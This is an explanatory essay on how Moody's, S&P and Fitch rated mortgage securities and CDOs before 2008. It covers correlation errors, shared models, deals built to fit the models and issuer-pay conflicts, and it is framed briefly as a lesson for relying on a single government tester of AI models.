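# Credit rating agencies before 2008 and what they imply for a single government tester of AI models

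## What did the credit rating agencies do before 2008, and who relied on them?

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower or a security is to fail to pay. In the years before 2008, investors and regulators in many countries relied on three of them, Moody's, Standard and Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. When all three made similar mistakes in rating securities built from American home loans, the losses spread across the financial system. The episode is a warning for the testing of advanced AI models, because if a single government body judges their risks for everyone, any mistake it makes will mislead everyone at the same time.

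Most of the detailed evidence about the agencies comes from two American inquiries that reported in 2011. One was the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which Congress created to examine the causes of the crisis at home and abroad. Stanford Law School's *FCIC at Stanford Law* now hosts its records. Four commissioners dissented, as Rusch reported in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*, and members of the House committee that received the report split along party lines over it. Dissenting views fill 126 of the report's 662 pages, according to FDLP's notice to federal libraries, *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011).

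*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* is a report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. It is often called the Levin-Coburn report after Carl Levin, a Democrat, and Tom Coburn, a Republican, who led the inquiry. The subcommittee's staff started in November 2008 and held more than 150 interviews and depositions. They could also subpoena documents, which is why the report contains so much of the agencies' internal email. They studied only two rating agencies, Moody's and S&P. The inquiry did not cover Fitch (Insurance Journal, 2011), so the findings about how the two larger firms behaved may not apply to it.

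### What a rating is

A credit rating grades a borrower or a security by its risk of default. The top grade, AAA (triple-A), is meant for securities with almost no chance of default. AAA and the next three grades, AA, A and BBB, are called "investment grade". Anything lower is called "speculative" or, in market slang, "junk".

A triple-A bond can lose value because interest rates rise or because buyers stay away, and the rating covers neither event. The rating is also not a guarantee, so the agency pays nothing to the holder of a highly rated bond that defaults. S&P attached a disclaimer to its ratings, reprinted by Senate investigators in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, telling users that they "should not rely on any credit rating" when making an investment decision. Because a rating is essentially a ranking, triple-A securities may default less often than BBB securities, as the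 scale implies, and still default far more often than their buyers expected.

The three agencies issued about 98% of all ratings and collected about 90% of the industry's revenue, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. In *Markets*, a history of the industry, the economist Lawrence White (2010) attributed much of their central role in the American bond market to financial regulation. He wrote that issuers (the companies and banks that create and sell securities) had only these three agencies to turn to at the end of 2000, just as the market for securities based on subprime loans began to grow quickly. In a shorter account for the Mercatus Center, he wrote that the industry was never likely to have hundreds of small competitors, because experience, reputation and economies of scale matter a great deal in it. Regulators also made entry harder, and when the Securities and Exchange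 Commission (SEC) did let more firms in during the 2000s, the newcomers could not catch up.

Ratings were profitable. The agencies' revenue doubled between 2002 and 2007 (Levin, 2010, *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*), and issuers paid nearly $5 billion for ratings in 2006 (Brookings, *Credit Rating Agencies in the Crosshairs*).

### From one home loan to a CDO

For example, a family borrows in 2006 to buy a house with a subprime loan, which is a loan to someone with a weak credit record. The mortgage broker earns a commission, and may earn more by steering the family into a more expensive loan. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission described these payments in its conclusions, which Calculated Risk (2011) reproduced in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission report*. The lender earns fees and then sells the loan. If the family later defaults, someone else bears the loss, unless the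 buyer can force the lender to take the loan back. The broker and lender are the ones who deal with the family and can ask for its payslips, but the commission found that many lenders accepted borrowers' qualifications without checking them.

An investment bank buys the loan along with several thousand others and puts them into a trust. The trust issues a mortgage-backed security, which pays its holders out of the borrowers' instalments, and the bank earns a fee for arranging and selling it. The bank could read the loan files, but the FCIC concluded that financial institutions "made, bought, and sold mortgage securities they never examined". The National Credit Union Administration (2015), a federal regulator, later filed the FCIC's conclusions with a New York court.

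For many American mortgages, a guarantee made that neglect fairly harmless to investors. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that investors believed the government would stand behind, promised to cover defaults in the pools they sold. In return they kept roughly 0.20 to 0.25 percentage points of the yearly interest, according to the FCIC staff paper *Securitization and the Mortgage Crisis* (2010). The family's subprime loan does not meet their standards, so its pool has no guarantee. Jim Callahan, a former Salomon Brothers trader, told the FCIC that the question with a Fannie or Freddie security was when the money would come back. Investors in the new, unguaranteed securities had to ask whether they would get it back at all, and S&P and Moody's made a business of answering that question.

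The bank also divides the security into tranches, slices that take losses in a fixed order, starting from the bottom. For example, a $100 million pool might have a senior tranche of $80 million, a middle tranche of $15 million and a bottom tranche of $5 million. If defaults cost the pool $8 million, the bottom tranche is wiped out, the middle one loses $3 million and the senior one loses nothing. Senior holders lose money only if losses exceed $20 million. The agencies grade each tranche separately and give the senior one the triple-A.

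Senior tranches sold easily, but the middle ones, typically rated BBB or A, were hard to sell even though they paid a good return. The FCIC chapter *The CDO Machine* describes how banks "created the investor", as a Credit Suisse banker put it, by building collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities backed by a pool of other debts. In these years banks built CDOs largely from the middle tranches of many mortgage pools, then divided each CDO into tranches of its own. The agencies rated most of each CDO triple-A because they reasoned that tranches from different pools would seldom go bad together.

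In one real case the commission traced, most of the lower-rated tranches of a Citigroup mortgage-backed security ended up in CDOs. One buyer was Kleros Real Estate Funding III, a CDO underwritten by the Swiss bank UBS and managed by a subsidiary of the investment company Cohen & Company. Kleros also held junior tranches of other mortgage securities, and at least half of its own tranches rated below triple-A went into other CDOs. A missed payment by our family could therefore pass through three layers of securities before an investor lost money.

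At the CDO stage, underwriters, managers, rating agencies and the firms that insured the deals all took fees that rose with the dollar value sold. Few of them looked at the underlying loans. Michael Lamont, a former co-head of the CDO business at Deutsche Bank, told the FCIC that it was not his job to decide whether the agencies' models rested on the right assumptions. Chris Ricciardi, who had run the CDO desk at Merrill Lynch, said he did not track how CDOs performed after he underwrote them. Managers chose the collateral, and Wing Chau, who ran two management firms, said he relied on the ratings. At least two agencies rated most deals, but their views "tended to be in sync", so they did little to check each other.

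The underwriter carried the risk of losses for the six to nine months it spent collecting the tranches. After the sale, the risk passed to the CDO's investors, or to the insurer AIG and similar firms that sold credit default swaps, which reimburse an investor's losses in exchange for a regular premium. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, all big arrangers of CDOs, suffered some of the greatest losses because they had believed their own models and kept the tranches that looked safest. Their losses do not fit well with the idea that the banks knew what they were selling and pushed the danger onto outsiders.

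In *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff paper, Ashcraft and Schuermann (2008) counted seven "informational frictions" in the subprime chain, or problems that arise because one party knows less than another. A buyer at the end of the chain faced all seven at once.

### Why buyers used the grade

That buyer could in principle have repeated the analysis, but for a CDO with 100 tranches, each from a pool of 3,000 loans, this meant examining 300,000 loans and modeling how each pool shared out its losses. Pension funds, insurance companies and university endowments bought these securities. The securities were so complex that these investors often relied on ratings to decide whether they "could or should buy", according to the Senate investigators' report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*.

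Ratings affected what investors were allowed to buy as well as what they thought they should buy. Many pension funds and money market funds could hold only highly rated debt, sometimes because of the fund's own policy and sometimes because of the law. Money market funds hold short-term debt, and savers treat them almost like bank accounts. For funds with these limits, a triple-A rating settled whether they were allowed to buy a security. A buyer's private opinion that the security was worse than its rating had no formal role in the decision, though it could still lead the buyer to decline.

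Investors abroad had a different reason to rely on ratings. The FCIC found that they wanted something nearly as safe as US government bonds with a slightly higher return, and that triple-A mortgage securities seemed to offer this. A foreign bank with no staff who knew the housing market in Nevada or Florida had little basis for questioning the rating.

The ratings' record up to then was also good. Chau told the commission that their stability and consistency had lulled him and many other investors into a sense of comfort. Meanwhile, the people best able to challenge the ratings were leaving the market. In earlier mortgage securities, bond insurers had protected investors from losses and analysed the deals themselves. CDO managers, whose income grew with the assets they held, then bid up the prices of the middle tranches until the traditional buyers dropped out. Mark Adelson, then an analyst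 at Nomura Securities, described the new buyers to the FCIC as "derivatives folks", mostly without a background in mortgages or real estate. This loss of expertise seems to deserve more attention than the complexity of the securities, since complexity alone would not have driven out the people who could understand them.

Large banks and their supervisors relied on ratings much as the pension funds did. Citigroup's chief executive told the commission that a multibillion-dollar position in highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention". Ratings do not measure how easily a security can be sold, but according to Brookings, Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, testified that many regulators, including her own agency, had assumed triple-A securities would stay easy to sell.

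### From the boom to September 2008

The median American house price rose by 50% after inflation in the five years up to 2006. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* shows that lending standards fell over the same period. In 2005, 43% of first-time buyers put no money down. By 2006 subprime loans made up 13.5% of mortgage lending, a fivefold increase since 2001. All the riskier types of loan together made up nearly half of new mortgages. Borrowers who could not keep up their payments could refinance as long as prices kept rising.

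House prices peaked in 2006. Two sizeable subprime lenders failed that December, and 22 had closed by late February 2007. Nearly 10% of subprime loans were delinquent in January 2007, 68% more than a year earlier. Moody's and S&P cut some ratings that spring but kept giving triple-A ratings to new mortgage securities and CDOs. In the first week of July, S&P issued more than 1,500 new ratings on mortgage securities, almost as many as in an average month of the previous quarter.

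The mass downgrades began the following week. On July 10 Moody's downgraded 399 subprime securities, and S&P announced that it might downgrade 612, with an original value of $7.35 billion; two days later it downgraded 498 of them. In October Moody's downgraded more than 270 CDO securities. On January 30, 2008, S&P downgraded or put on warning over 6,300 subprime securities and over 1,900 CDO securities, with a combined original value of about $534 billion. Some of the ratings were less than a year old.

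Investors who could not hold anything below investment grade had to sell at the same time. The market for subprime securities froze and then collapsed. Firms around the world held securities that they could not sell or confidently value. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, AIG came close to collapse, and credit markets seized up.

Accounts differ on how much of this the downgrades caused. The Senate investigators wrote that they were perhaps the immediate trigger of the crisis. S&P replied, in a statement that appeared in HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*, that its downgrades reflected a deterioration in credit quality and "were not a cause of it". These claims are partly compatible, because S&P was referring to the loans and the investigators to the market for the securities. Families were missing payments months before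 July 2007, and the downgrades didn't cause that, but a lower grade could by itself force a sale of securities. The FCIC's majority went further than the Senate investigators and wrote that the crisis "could not have happened without the rating agencies", in a passage that Calculated Risk quoted, though in the same conclusions it also blamed the Federal Reserve, the lenders and the boards of the big banks.

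*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* lists many reasons why the ratings were wrong and why the errors did so much damage, including a shortage of staff and resources. Three suspected causes are relevant to the comparison with AI testing. Issuers paid for the ratings of their own securities, which may have given the agencies a reason to be generous. The agencies used similar models and data, so if one made a mistaken assumption, the others were likely to make it too. Laws and regulations tied permissions and benefits to ratings, which gave buyers a reason to use a rating whether or not they believed it.

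## How could shared assumptions make so many top-rated securities fail together?

Investors in a triple-A tranche are paid in full as long as losses from defaults in the pool don't exceed what the tranches beneath theirs can absorb. To estimate how likely that is, an analyst has to decide how strongly borrowers tend to default together. Before 2008, the agencies greatly underestimated this tendency.

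### How a pool of risky loans yields a triple-A tranche

Suppose a pool holds ten equal loans, each with a 10% chance of defaulting over its life. The lower tranches absorb the first four defaults, so the senior tranche loses money only if five or more loans default. If the defaults are independent, meaning that one loan's default doesn't change the chance of another's, the probability of exactly k defaults is C(10,k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(10−k), where C(10,k) is the number of ways to pick k loans out of ten. Adding the probabilities for five to ten defaults gives a 0.16% chance that the senior tranche loses money.

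Ten loans that are each junk on their own can support a tranche that looks safe enough for a triple-A rating, the grade given to the safest companies. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) reproduces the default rates that Fitch derived from the history of corporate bonds. Over ten years, 0.19% of triple-A bonds defaulted, against 7.26% of bonds in the lowest investment grade.

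Suppose that loans made in one year out of ten run into falling house prices and each has a 55% chance of defaulting, while loans made in the other nine years have a 5% chance. The average is still 10% (0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5%), so someone who studied the long-run record of single loans would notice nothing unusual. But the chance of five or more defaults is about 74% in the bad year and under 0.01% in a good year. The weighted average of these is 7.4%, about 45 times the first answer. On Fitch's scale, that lowers the tranche from triple-A to just below investment grade.

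The two cases differ in their default correlation. For two identical loans, Coval and colleagues defined it as (q − p²) / (p(1 − p)), where p is the chance that one loan defaults and q is the chance that both do. With independent loans, q is 1%, which equals p², so the correlation is zero. In the version with the house-price fall, q is 3.25% and the correlation is 0.25. If the correlation were 1, all ten loans would default together or not at all, and the senior tranche would be as risky as a single loan.

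The agencies had little practice at estimating this number. As Coval and colleagues pointed out, most of the agencies' earlier business was rating individual companies, and an analyst grading one company's bond doesn't have to ask which other companies would fail with it. The ten investment-grade ratings are also close together, with yearly default rates from 0.02% to 0.75%, so an analyst needed great precision to give a tranche the right one. In the ten-loan example, even a 1% chance that the house-price version was true would put the tranche's risk at 0.24%, which is already too high for Fitch's triple-A. An analyst would therefore have to be more than 99% sure that the loans were independent to award that grade.

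Pooling also changes when losses arrive. In a large pool, individual misfortunes such as illness and divorce roughly average out, so the main remaining danger is something that hits everyone. An investor with 100 senior tranches like the one above would lose money on about 74 if all were from the bad year, and probably on none if all were from a good year. Coval and colleagues compared senior tranches to catastrophe bonds, which stop paying after a natural disaster. But a hurricane has little to do with the rest of the economy, while senior tranches fail in a deep recession, when their holders are losing money on their other investments. Ratings don't show when losses would come, so two triple-A securities could differ greatly in how likely they were to fail alongside other triple-A securities.

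### What re-pooling does to a small error

CDOs pooled the middle tranches of mortgage securities, so the same calculation applies with tranches in place of loans. Suppose that the middle tranche of each ten-loan pool fails when three or more loans default. If the loans default independently, the chance of this is 7.0%. Now suppose a bank builds a CDO from ten of these middle tranches, each from a different pool, and the CDO's senior tranche loses money only if five or more of them fail. If the tranches also fail independently, the risk is about 0.03%, several times lower than for Fitch's triple-A.

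With the house-price fall and all ten pools made in the same year, the risk of each middle tranche rises from 7.0% to 10.8%, which might look like a modest error on its own. The risk of the CDO's senior tranche rises more than 300 times, from 0.03% to 10%, because nearly every middle tranche fails in the bad year, causing the CDO to fail too.

Coval and colleagues simulated a more realistic version with 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of default over five years and a default correlation of 0.20 within its pool. Bondholders recovered half their money after a default. Each pool had a junior tranche that absorbed the first 6% of losses, a middle tranche that absorbed losses from 6% to 12%, and a senior tranche that absorbed the rest. The researchers then combined the 40 middle tranches into a second CDO, divided at the same points. On the starting assumptions, the middle tranches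 only just reached investment grade, yet 94% of the second CDO was rated triple-A. The table shows the ratings, without pluses and minuses, after the researchers changed one assumption at a time. "Unrated" means too risky for the scale.

| Tranche | Starting rating | Correlation 0.40 | Correlation 0.60 | Default chance 7.5% | Default chance 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First CDO, middle | BBB | BB | B | B | CCC |
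| First CDO, senior | AAA | A | BBB | AAA | A |
| Second CDO, middle | AAA | B | C | BBB | Unrated |
| Second CDO, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |

When the chance of default rises from 5% to 7.5%, the ratings of the underlying bonds fall only slightly, but the middle tranche of the second CDO falls from triple-A to the bottom of investment grade. At 10%, its expected payments fall by half. The senior tranche of the first CDO also loses its triple-A rating, but its expected payments fall by only about 0.01%, a loss too small for most holders to notice.

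The senior tranche of the second CDO fell to B when the researchers raised the default probability to 12.5%, although it looks safe in the table. They also assumed that bonds in different pools never default for a common reason. In real mortgage pools they did, so the simulation probably understates the second CDO's risk.

### Why the real pools were so alike

The assumption of low correlation was easier to defend for the early CDOs. *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, traced the contents of 727 CDOs that banks issued from 1999 to 2007. Mortgage-related securities made up only 21% of the CDOs issued in 1999 and 2000. The rest included aircraft leases, loans on manufactured homes and other debts with little in common. Many of those assets did badly in the recession of 2000–2001, and the industry concluded that diversification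 for its own sake was unwise. Managers moved into housing, which had performed well. By 2006, subprime securities and tranches of other CDOs dominated the pools.

The agencies gave better ratings to mortgage pools with loans from across the country, so banks assembled pools that way. This made each pool less vulnerable to a slump in one city but more like the other pools. Moody's later gave CDOs credit for holding securities from different dealers. Cordell and colleagues remarked that this would have made sense if Citigroup had lent mostly in the Northeast and Lehman mostly in California, but the dealers' pools covered much the same places. The pools also held loans from the same period, since banks securitized subprime loans soon after lenders made them.

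The same securities then appeared in many CDOs at once. Nearly 5,500 BBB-rated subprime securities appeared about 37,000 times in the 727 CDOs. Banks could reuse securities this way because a CDO could take on a security's risk by selling a credit default swap on it, without owning it, and other CDOs could sell swaps on the same security. In this way $64 billion of BBB subprime securities became $140 billion of CDO collateral. One CDO, Abacus 2007-AC1, consisted entirely of 90 such swaps worth $2 billion, on securities with an original value of $1.24 billion.

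An investor who bought several CDOs for safety could therefore be buying the same BBB securities several times. Cordell and colleagues thought the agencies had little chance to see how this overlap undermined their correlation assumptions, because the agencies rated one deal at a time. They also showed that someone could have traced the overlap, since each security had an identification number and a commercial database, Intex, listed what most of the CDOs held.

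The loss protection beneath the triple-A tranches didn't allow for any of this. The tranches below the average triple-A tranche of a subprime mortgage security could absorb losses of up to 23% of the pool. A CDO made mainly of BBB subprime securities had similar protection, 25% beneath its junior triple-A tranche. But losses of 8% in the mortgage pools were enough to wipe out the BBB securities. If every pool lost 15%, the average triple-A mortgage tranche would still have eight percentage points of protection left, while a CDO built wholly from BBB tranches would lose everything, including its triple-A tranches.

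Forecasters in early 2007 expected subprime pools to lose 3% to 5%. Cordell and colleagues calculated that losses of only 1.5 to 2.5 times the expected level would leave these CDOs worthless. The agencies usually defend themselves by saying that the collapse in house prices was unprecedented and that most other people also failed to foresee it. The collapse was unusual, but this defence is weaker if the CDOs could have failed in a much milder one, as these calculations suggest.

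### The models and the house-price data

In 1996, Moody's analysts published one solution to the correlation problem, the binomial expansion technique. The analyst replaces the real pool with a smaller number of imaginary loans that are identical and independent. Moody's called that number the diversity score. A pool of 100 bonds from related industries might get a score of 20. The binomial formula then gives the probability of each possible number of defaults. The analyst calculates what the tranche would lose in each case, averages those losses, weighted by probability, and compares the average with the maximum Moody's allowed for the rating.

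A score of ten treats the ten loans as independent, which puts the senior tranche's risk at 0.16%. With a score of five, each imaginary loan is twice as large, three of them must default before the tranche loses money, and the risk is 0.86%. For the house-price version, the appropriate score is about three, because that roughly matches the spread of possible losses. The method then gives a risk of 2.8%, much worse than triple-A but still well below the true 7.4%, because independent loans, however few, cannot reproduce a year in which most borrowers get into trouble for the same reason.

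By the time of the boom, all three agencies also offered CDO software that used a copula, a way of linking many risks through their correlations. In the common Gaussian version, the computer draws a score for each loan from a bell curve. Part of the score is shared by all the loans, and the rest is specific to that loan. A loan defaults if its score falls below a cut-off, which the analyst sets so that the loan defaults as often as its rating implies. The computer repeats the draw many thousands of times and counts how often the losses reach each tranche. The larger the shared part of the score, the more often the loans default together.

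In the small ten-loan example, at least, a wrong default correlation causes a much larger error than the bell-curve shape of the Gaussian copula, which has had a poor reputation since 2008. With the correct correlation of 0.25, the copula puts the senior tranche's risk at about 6%, fairly close to 7.4%, but with a correlation of zero it gives 0.16%. The agencies had to infer the correlation from past defaults, few of which were relevant.

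Large-scale subprime lending was new. Coval and colleagues reported that lenders made about $97 billion of subprime loans in 1996 and about $600 billion in 2006. Senate investigators found in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* that the models Moody's and S&P used from 2004 to 2007 relied on data that were inadequate for such high-risk loans. The available records came largely from years in which house prices rose, when struggling borrowers could usually sell the house or refinance. Even a careful statistician would have found from those records that defaults were rare and mostly unconnected.

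In a telephone call in March 2007, Fitch's staff told the investment firm First Pacific Advisors that the agency's model relied on borrowers' credit scores and on house prices rising by a low or middling single-digit percentage a year, as they had for 50 years. Robert Rodriguez, the firm's chief executive, described the call in a speech that Coval and colleagues quoted. One of Rodriguez's colleagues asked what would happen if prices stayed flat for a long time, and Fitch's staff replied that the model would start to break down. If prices fell by 1% or 2% a year for an extended period, they said, it would break down completely, and the damage might reach the AA or triple-A tranches.

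Fitch's staff knew this when asked, yet their ratings depended on a single path for house prices instead of giving some weight to others. Coval and colleagues recommended a Bayesian method, in which the analyst treats the default rate and the correlation as uncertain and averages over the plausible values. They acknowledged that banks could have issued far fewer triple-A securities under this method.

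Analysts at Lehman Brothers had reached a similar view of the cushions two years earlier. In a 2005 report cited by Cordell and colleagues, they judged that the protection beneath new BBB subprime securities suited house prices rising by 5% to 8% a year for the life of the loans. They warned that the agencies might have to downgrade these securities if growth merely slowed to 5% by the end of 2005. Lehman continued to arrange mortgage deals after the report came out.

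### How far the agencies' methods were really alike

The agencies defined their grades differently. Moody's graded a tranche by its expected loss, which is the chance of default multiplied by the share of the money investors would lose in a default. S&P and Fitch looked mainly at the chance of default. For example, two tranches might each have a 1% chance of default, but one would lose a tenth of its value and the other all of it. They are equally risky by chance of default, but the second is ten times worse by expected loss. The agencies also made separate mistakes. In May 2008 Moody's acknowledged that a programming error had led it to give triple-A ratings to billions of dollars of complex securities.

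The agencies' methods had converged, though, on the points that mattered most for CDOs. Their three software packages, Fitch's VECTOR, Moody's CDOROM and S&P's CDO Evaluator, all used versions of the copula. The SEC noted in 2008 that the agencies also often used their own existing ratings of mortgage securities as inputs when they rated CDOs. If an agency had rated a BBB mortgage tranche too generously, it carried the mistake into every CDO that held the tranche.

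Cordell and colleagues compared losses on 1,840 CDO tranches that were rated triple-A or ranked above a triple-A tranche, grouping them by which agencies had rated them. They found no significant difference between the main groups, which covered 94% of the tranches, and took this as consistent with the agencies using similar models. The evidence is weaker than it sounds because Moody's and S&P had both rated about nine tenths of the tranches, which left few for comparing those two agencies. The 23 tranches that S&P rated alone did better than the rest and the 21 that Moody's rated with Fitch did worse, but groups this small can differ by chance.

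The software and the treatment of house prices are better evidence of shared assumptions than the losses are. They suggest that the agencies' formulas mattered less than their common lack of experience with a national housing slump. Even three quite different formulas would have produced the same errors if analysts had estimated the correlation from the same good years.

Many of the banks seem to have accepted the same assumptions, as their own losses suggest. Cordell and colleagues compared the performance of CDOs arranged by different dealers, after allowing for the type of deal and the year. The CDOs arranged by Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, Bear Stearns and UBS performed worst, and all four banks suffered large losses on CDOs themselves. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank, which were betting against subprime mortgages, ranked seventh and eleventh worst out of 17, and their CDOs did not perform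 significantly worse than those of small dealers. If the main explanation had been that banks deliberately offloaded bad assets onto investors, one would expect those two to rank among the worst.

### Building deals to fit the model

A company can change its business only slowly to get a better rating, but a bank assembling a CDO can change the contents and the size of every tranche before it sells anything. The agencies gave banks the tools to check how those changes would affect the rating. Fitch published a full description of its CDO model and a spreadsheet that anyone could download. The international body of securities regulators encouraged such openness in a 2004 code of conduct. Cordell and colleagues noted that this openness let dealers easily anticipate how much protection a tranche needed for the rating they wanted.

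In the independent ten-loan example, a senior tranche that can survive three defaults has a 1.3% chance of loss, and one that can survive four has a 0.16% chance. A bank with the model would choose four, the thinnest cushion that earns a triple-A, because a thinner cushion leaves more of the pool to sell as triple-A. The tranche then passes with almost no margin for error. Triple-A companies do not set their finances to only just pass, and some are much safer than the grade requires.

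The bank can also choose what goes into the pool. If a model treats all BBB mortgage securities as equally risky, but investors consider some of them worse and demand a higher yield, a bank gains by filling the CDO with the high-yielding ones, because they bring in more income without lowering the rating. The BBB securities in the CDO will then be worse on average than those in the market, even if the agency's figures were right for the market as a whole. This problem arises from the use of the model, so a test of its accuracy on past securities would not reveal it.

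Cordell and colleagues concluded from CDO losses that firms had picked securities mainly for their yield, and had probably picked the riskier ones in every category. Triple-A CDO tranches that paid a higher margin over the benchmark interest rate lost more, even after the researchers allowed for the year, the type of assets and the structure of the deal. No type of asset reduced a CDO's losses, including types considered safer than subprime mortgages.

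The output was enormous. About 60% of all structured securities worldwide had a triple-A rating, according to Fitch figures that Coval and colleagues cited, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds. CDOs were also built to a common pattern, and Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) argued that this compounded any mistake in a rating model across the many deals that issuers had designed with it. A wrong grade for one company misleads the holders of that company's debt. When banks use a faulty model as a design tool, they are likely to produce more of whatever the model underestimates. (Analysts also sometimes approved more triple-A than their models supported, which is a separate problem from the models themselves.)

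### How wrong were the grades?

Judged by later downgrades, most of the triple-A ratings given to mortgage securities just before the crisis failed. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that Moody's downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Senate investigators counted only cuts to junk status, and in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* they reported that more than 90% of triple-A subprime securities from 2006 and 2007 had been cut that far. The two figures don't conflict, because they cover different groups of securities.

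CDOs did no better. Merrill Lynch underwrote 30 triple-A tranches of mortgage and consumer-debt CDOs in 2007, and 27 of them fell to junk. Maxim Group managed eight mortgage CDOs. Two defaulted on interest payments, including payments to holders of triple-A tranches, and the other six fell to junk, including their triple-A tranches. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission described Maxim's results as typical of the industry.

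Losses on triple-A mortgage securities, however, were small on average. Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, followed payments on mortgage securities without a government-backed guarantee up to the end of 2013. Those originally rated triple-A had lost 2.3% on average, and the subprime ones among them had done particularly well. Moody's came to expect only about 4% of triple-A subprime securities from 2005 to 2007 to suffer any loss of principal or lasting default.

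For CDOs, Cordell and colleagues estimated total write-downs of $420 billion on $641 billion of securities, or 65%. Senior triple-A tranches lost 55% on average. Junior triple-A tranches, which had the same top rating but took losses earlier, lost 80%, and more than half of them lost everything. About 71% of the total write-downs had already occurred by March 2011, and they estimated the rest from the market value of the remaining assets, so a different method could not change the results much. Later CDOs did worst, with losses rising from 20% to 29% for those issued from 1999 to 2003 to 84% for those issued in 2007.

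A downgrade and a cash loss can differ this much because a rating of default risk drops as soon as any loss becomes likely, however small. In the earlier example, a $100 million pool had a senior tranche of $80 million. If defaults cost the pool $22 million, the senior tranche has defaulted, and an agency that grades by the chance of default must give it the lowest grade. But its holders have lost only $2 million, or 2.5%. If they could wait, they could get nearly all of their money back from a security rated junk. The same happened to the senior tranche of the first CDO in the simulation, which lost its triple-A rating but almost none of its expected payments.

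The CDO holders had no such remainder to wait for, because their claims rested largely on the BBB tier of the mortgage securities, which was collapsing. An index of 20 BBB subprime securities, built from loans made around the end of 2006, fell from above 98 cents on the dollar to roughly 5 cents by August 2008. The agencies' worst errors were therefore in the lower mortgage tranches, which they rated investment grade, and in the CDOs, where they assumed that those tranches would not all fail at once. These errors affected a smaller market than the downgrade figures might suggest. Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*.

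The small cash losses do not fully justify the triple-A mortgage ratings either. If 0.19% of triple-A corporate bonds default within ten years, their average loss is at most 0.19%, even if every defaulting bond pays nothing. The 2.3% loss that Ospina and Uhlig found on triple-A mortgage securities is about twelve times that.

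## Did being paid by the issuer bias the ratings?

Most studies that looked for a bias in favour of issuers found one. The size of the bias is harder to estimate, because the agencies' assumptions about house prices would have produced bad ratings even if no bank had paid for them.

### Why the agencies began to charge issuers

For most of the twentieth century, the agencies sold their ratings to investors. Bush's *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* traces that business back to 1909 and gives several reasons why it stopped working. Subscribers could photocopy the ratings for others, and non-subscribers could learn something about a rating from the bond's price. Subscriptions also brought in too little to pay for the staff that larger and more complicated markets required.

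Issuers had a reason to pay for ratings instead, since well-informed investors will pay more for a bond. Issuers could also show the agencies confidential information. Before 1970 the agencies had used only public information, and their ratings had not outperformed other measures of risk. Once issuers paid, an agency could publish its ratings for free, so it no longer mattered if people copied them.

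Moody's switched to charging issuers in 1970, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, and S&P followed in 1974. Bush reports that issuers' fees eventually supplied about 90% of the industry's revenue.

The conflict of interest was obvious from the start, and the agencies had rules to contain it. Committees decided the ratings, fees followed a fixed schedule, and analysts faced limits on their own investments. In 2003 SEC staff concluded that issuers' influence did not create significant conflicts. But in 2008 they found that some agencies had let key participants in the ratings process join fee discussions, against the agencies' own policies.

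### Why structured securities sharpened the conflict

A manufacturer that sells a bond every few years is one of hundreds of such clients, so an agency can afford to disappoint it. But mortgage securities and CDOs came from a handful of banks that repeatedly brought new deals. Lucas (2023), who had worked at Moody's and analysed CDOs for JPMorgan and UBS, made this comparison in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*.

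The banks could also see a rating before they paid for it. Until 2008, the agencies charged nothing for their first review of a pool of mortgages, so a bank could get previews from several agencies and then hire the agency whose preview it liked best. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) reports that a bank that disliked the proposed rating of a CDO could pay a small fee to break the contract and keep the rating secret. An agency that took a strict view therefore did most of the work for little pay, and investors never learned its opinion.

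Eric Kolchinsky, who had managed CDO ratings at Moody's, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he was able to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker then went to another agency and got the two triple-A ratings he wanted. Gary Witt, another former Moody's manager, said that underwriters were more than willing to threaten to drop an agency to win an argument.

Such threats were credible because most CDOs carried only two ratings, so a bank could leave out one of the three agencies and still complete its deal. The excluded agency lost a fee in a fast-growing business. Griffin and colleagues also cited Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund, who found that ratings were more inflated for the types of security that earned the agencies more income.

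### How payment can raise a rating

An agency may knowingly relax its standards to win business, which economists call "rating catering". Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro modelled the choice as a trade-off between the fee an agency earns now and the reputation it may lose later. Suppose a generous rating brings in an extra $1 million, but the agency would lose $50 million in future business if investors discovered the generosity. The agency gains on average if the chance of discovery is below 2%. Discovery is less likely in a boom because few securities default. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro concluded that agencies are more likely to inflate ratings in booms, when investors are also more trusting, and that competition between agencies worsens the problem.

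Rating shopping can raise ratings even if no agency sets or bends its standards to please banks, because standards differ between agencies and banks can choose the loosest. S&P's model for CDOs of corporate debt assumed no correlation between companies in different industries. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, quoted analysts at Wachovia who called this assumption "outdated and implausible" and were not surprised that S&P dominated part of that market. When S&P updated its CDO criteria in December 2005, it put tranches from 18 deals on watch. Fourteen of those deals carried no other agency's rating, which Mark Adelson of Nomura took as a probable sign of shopping.

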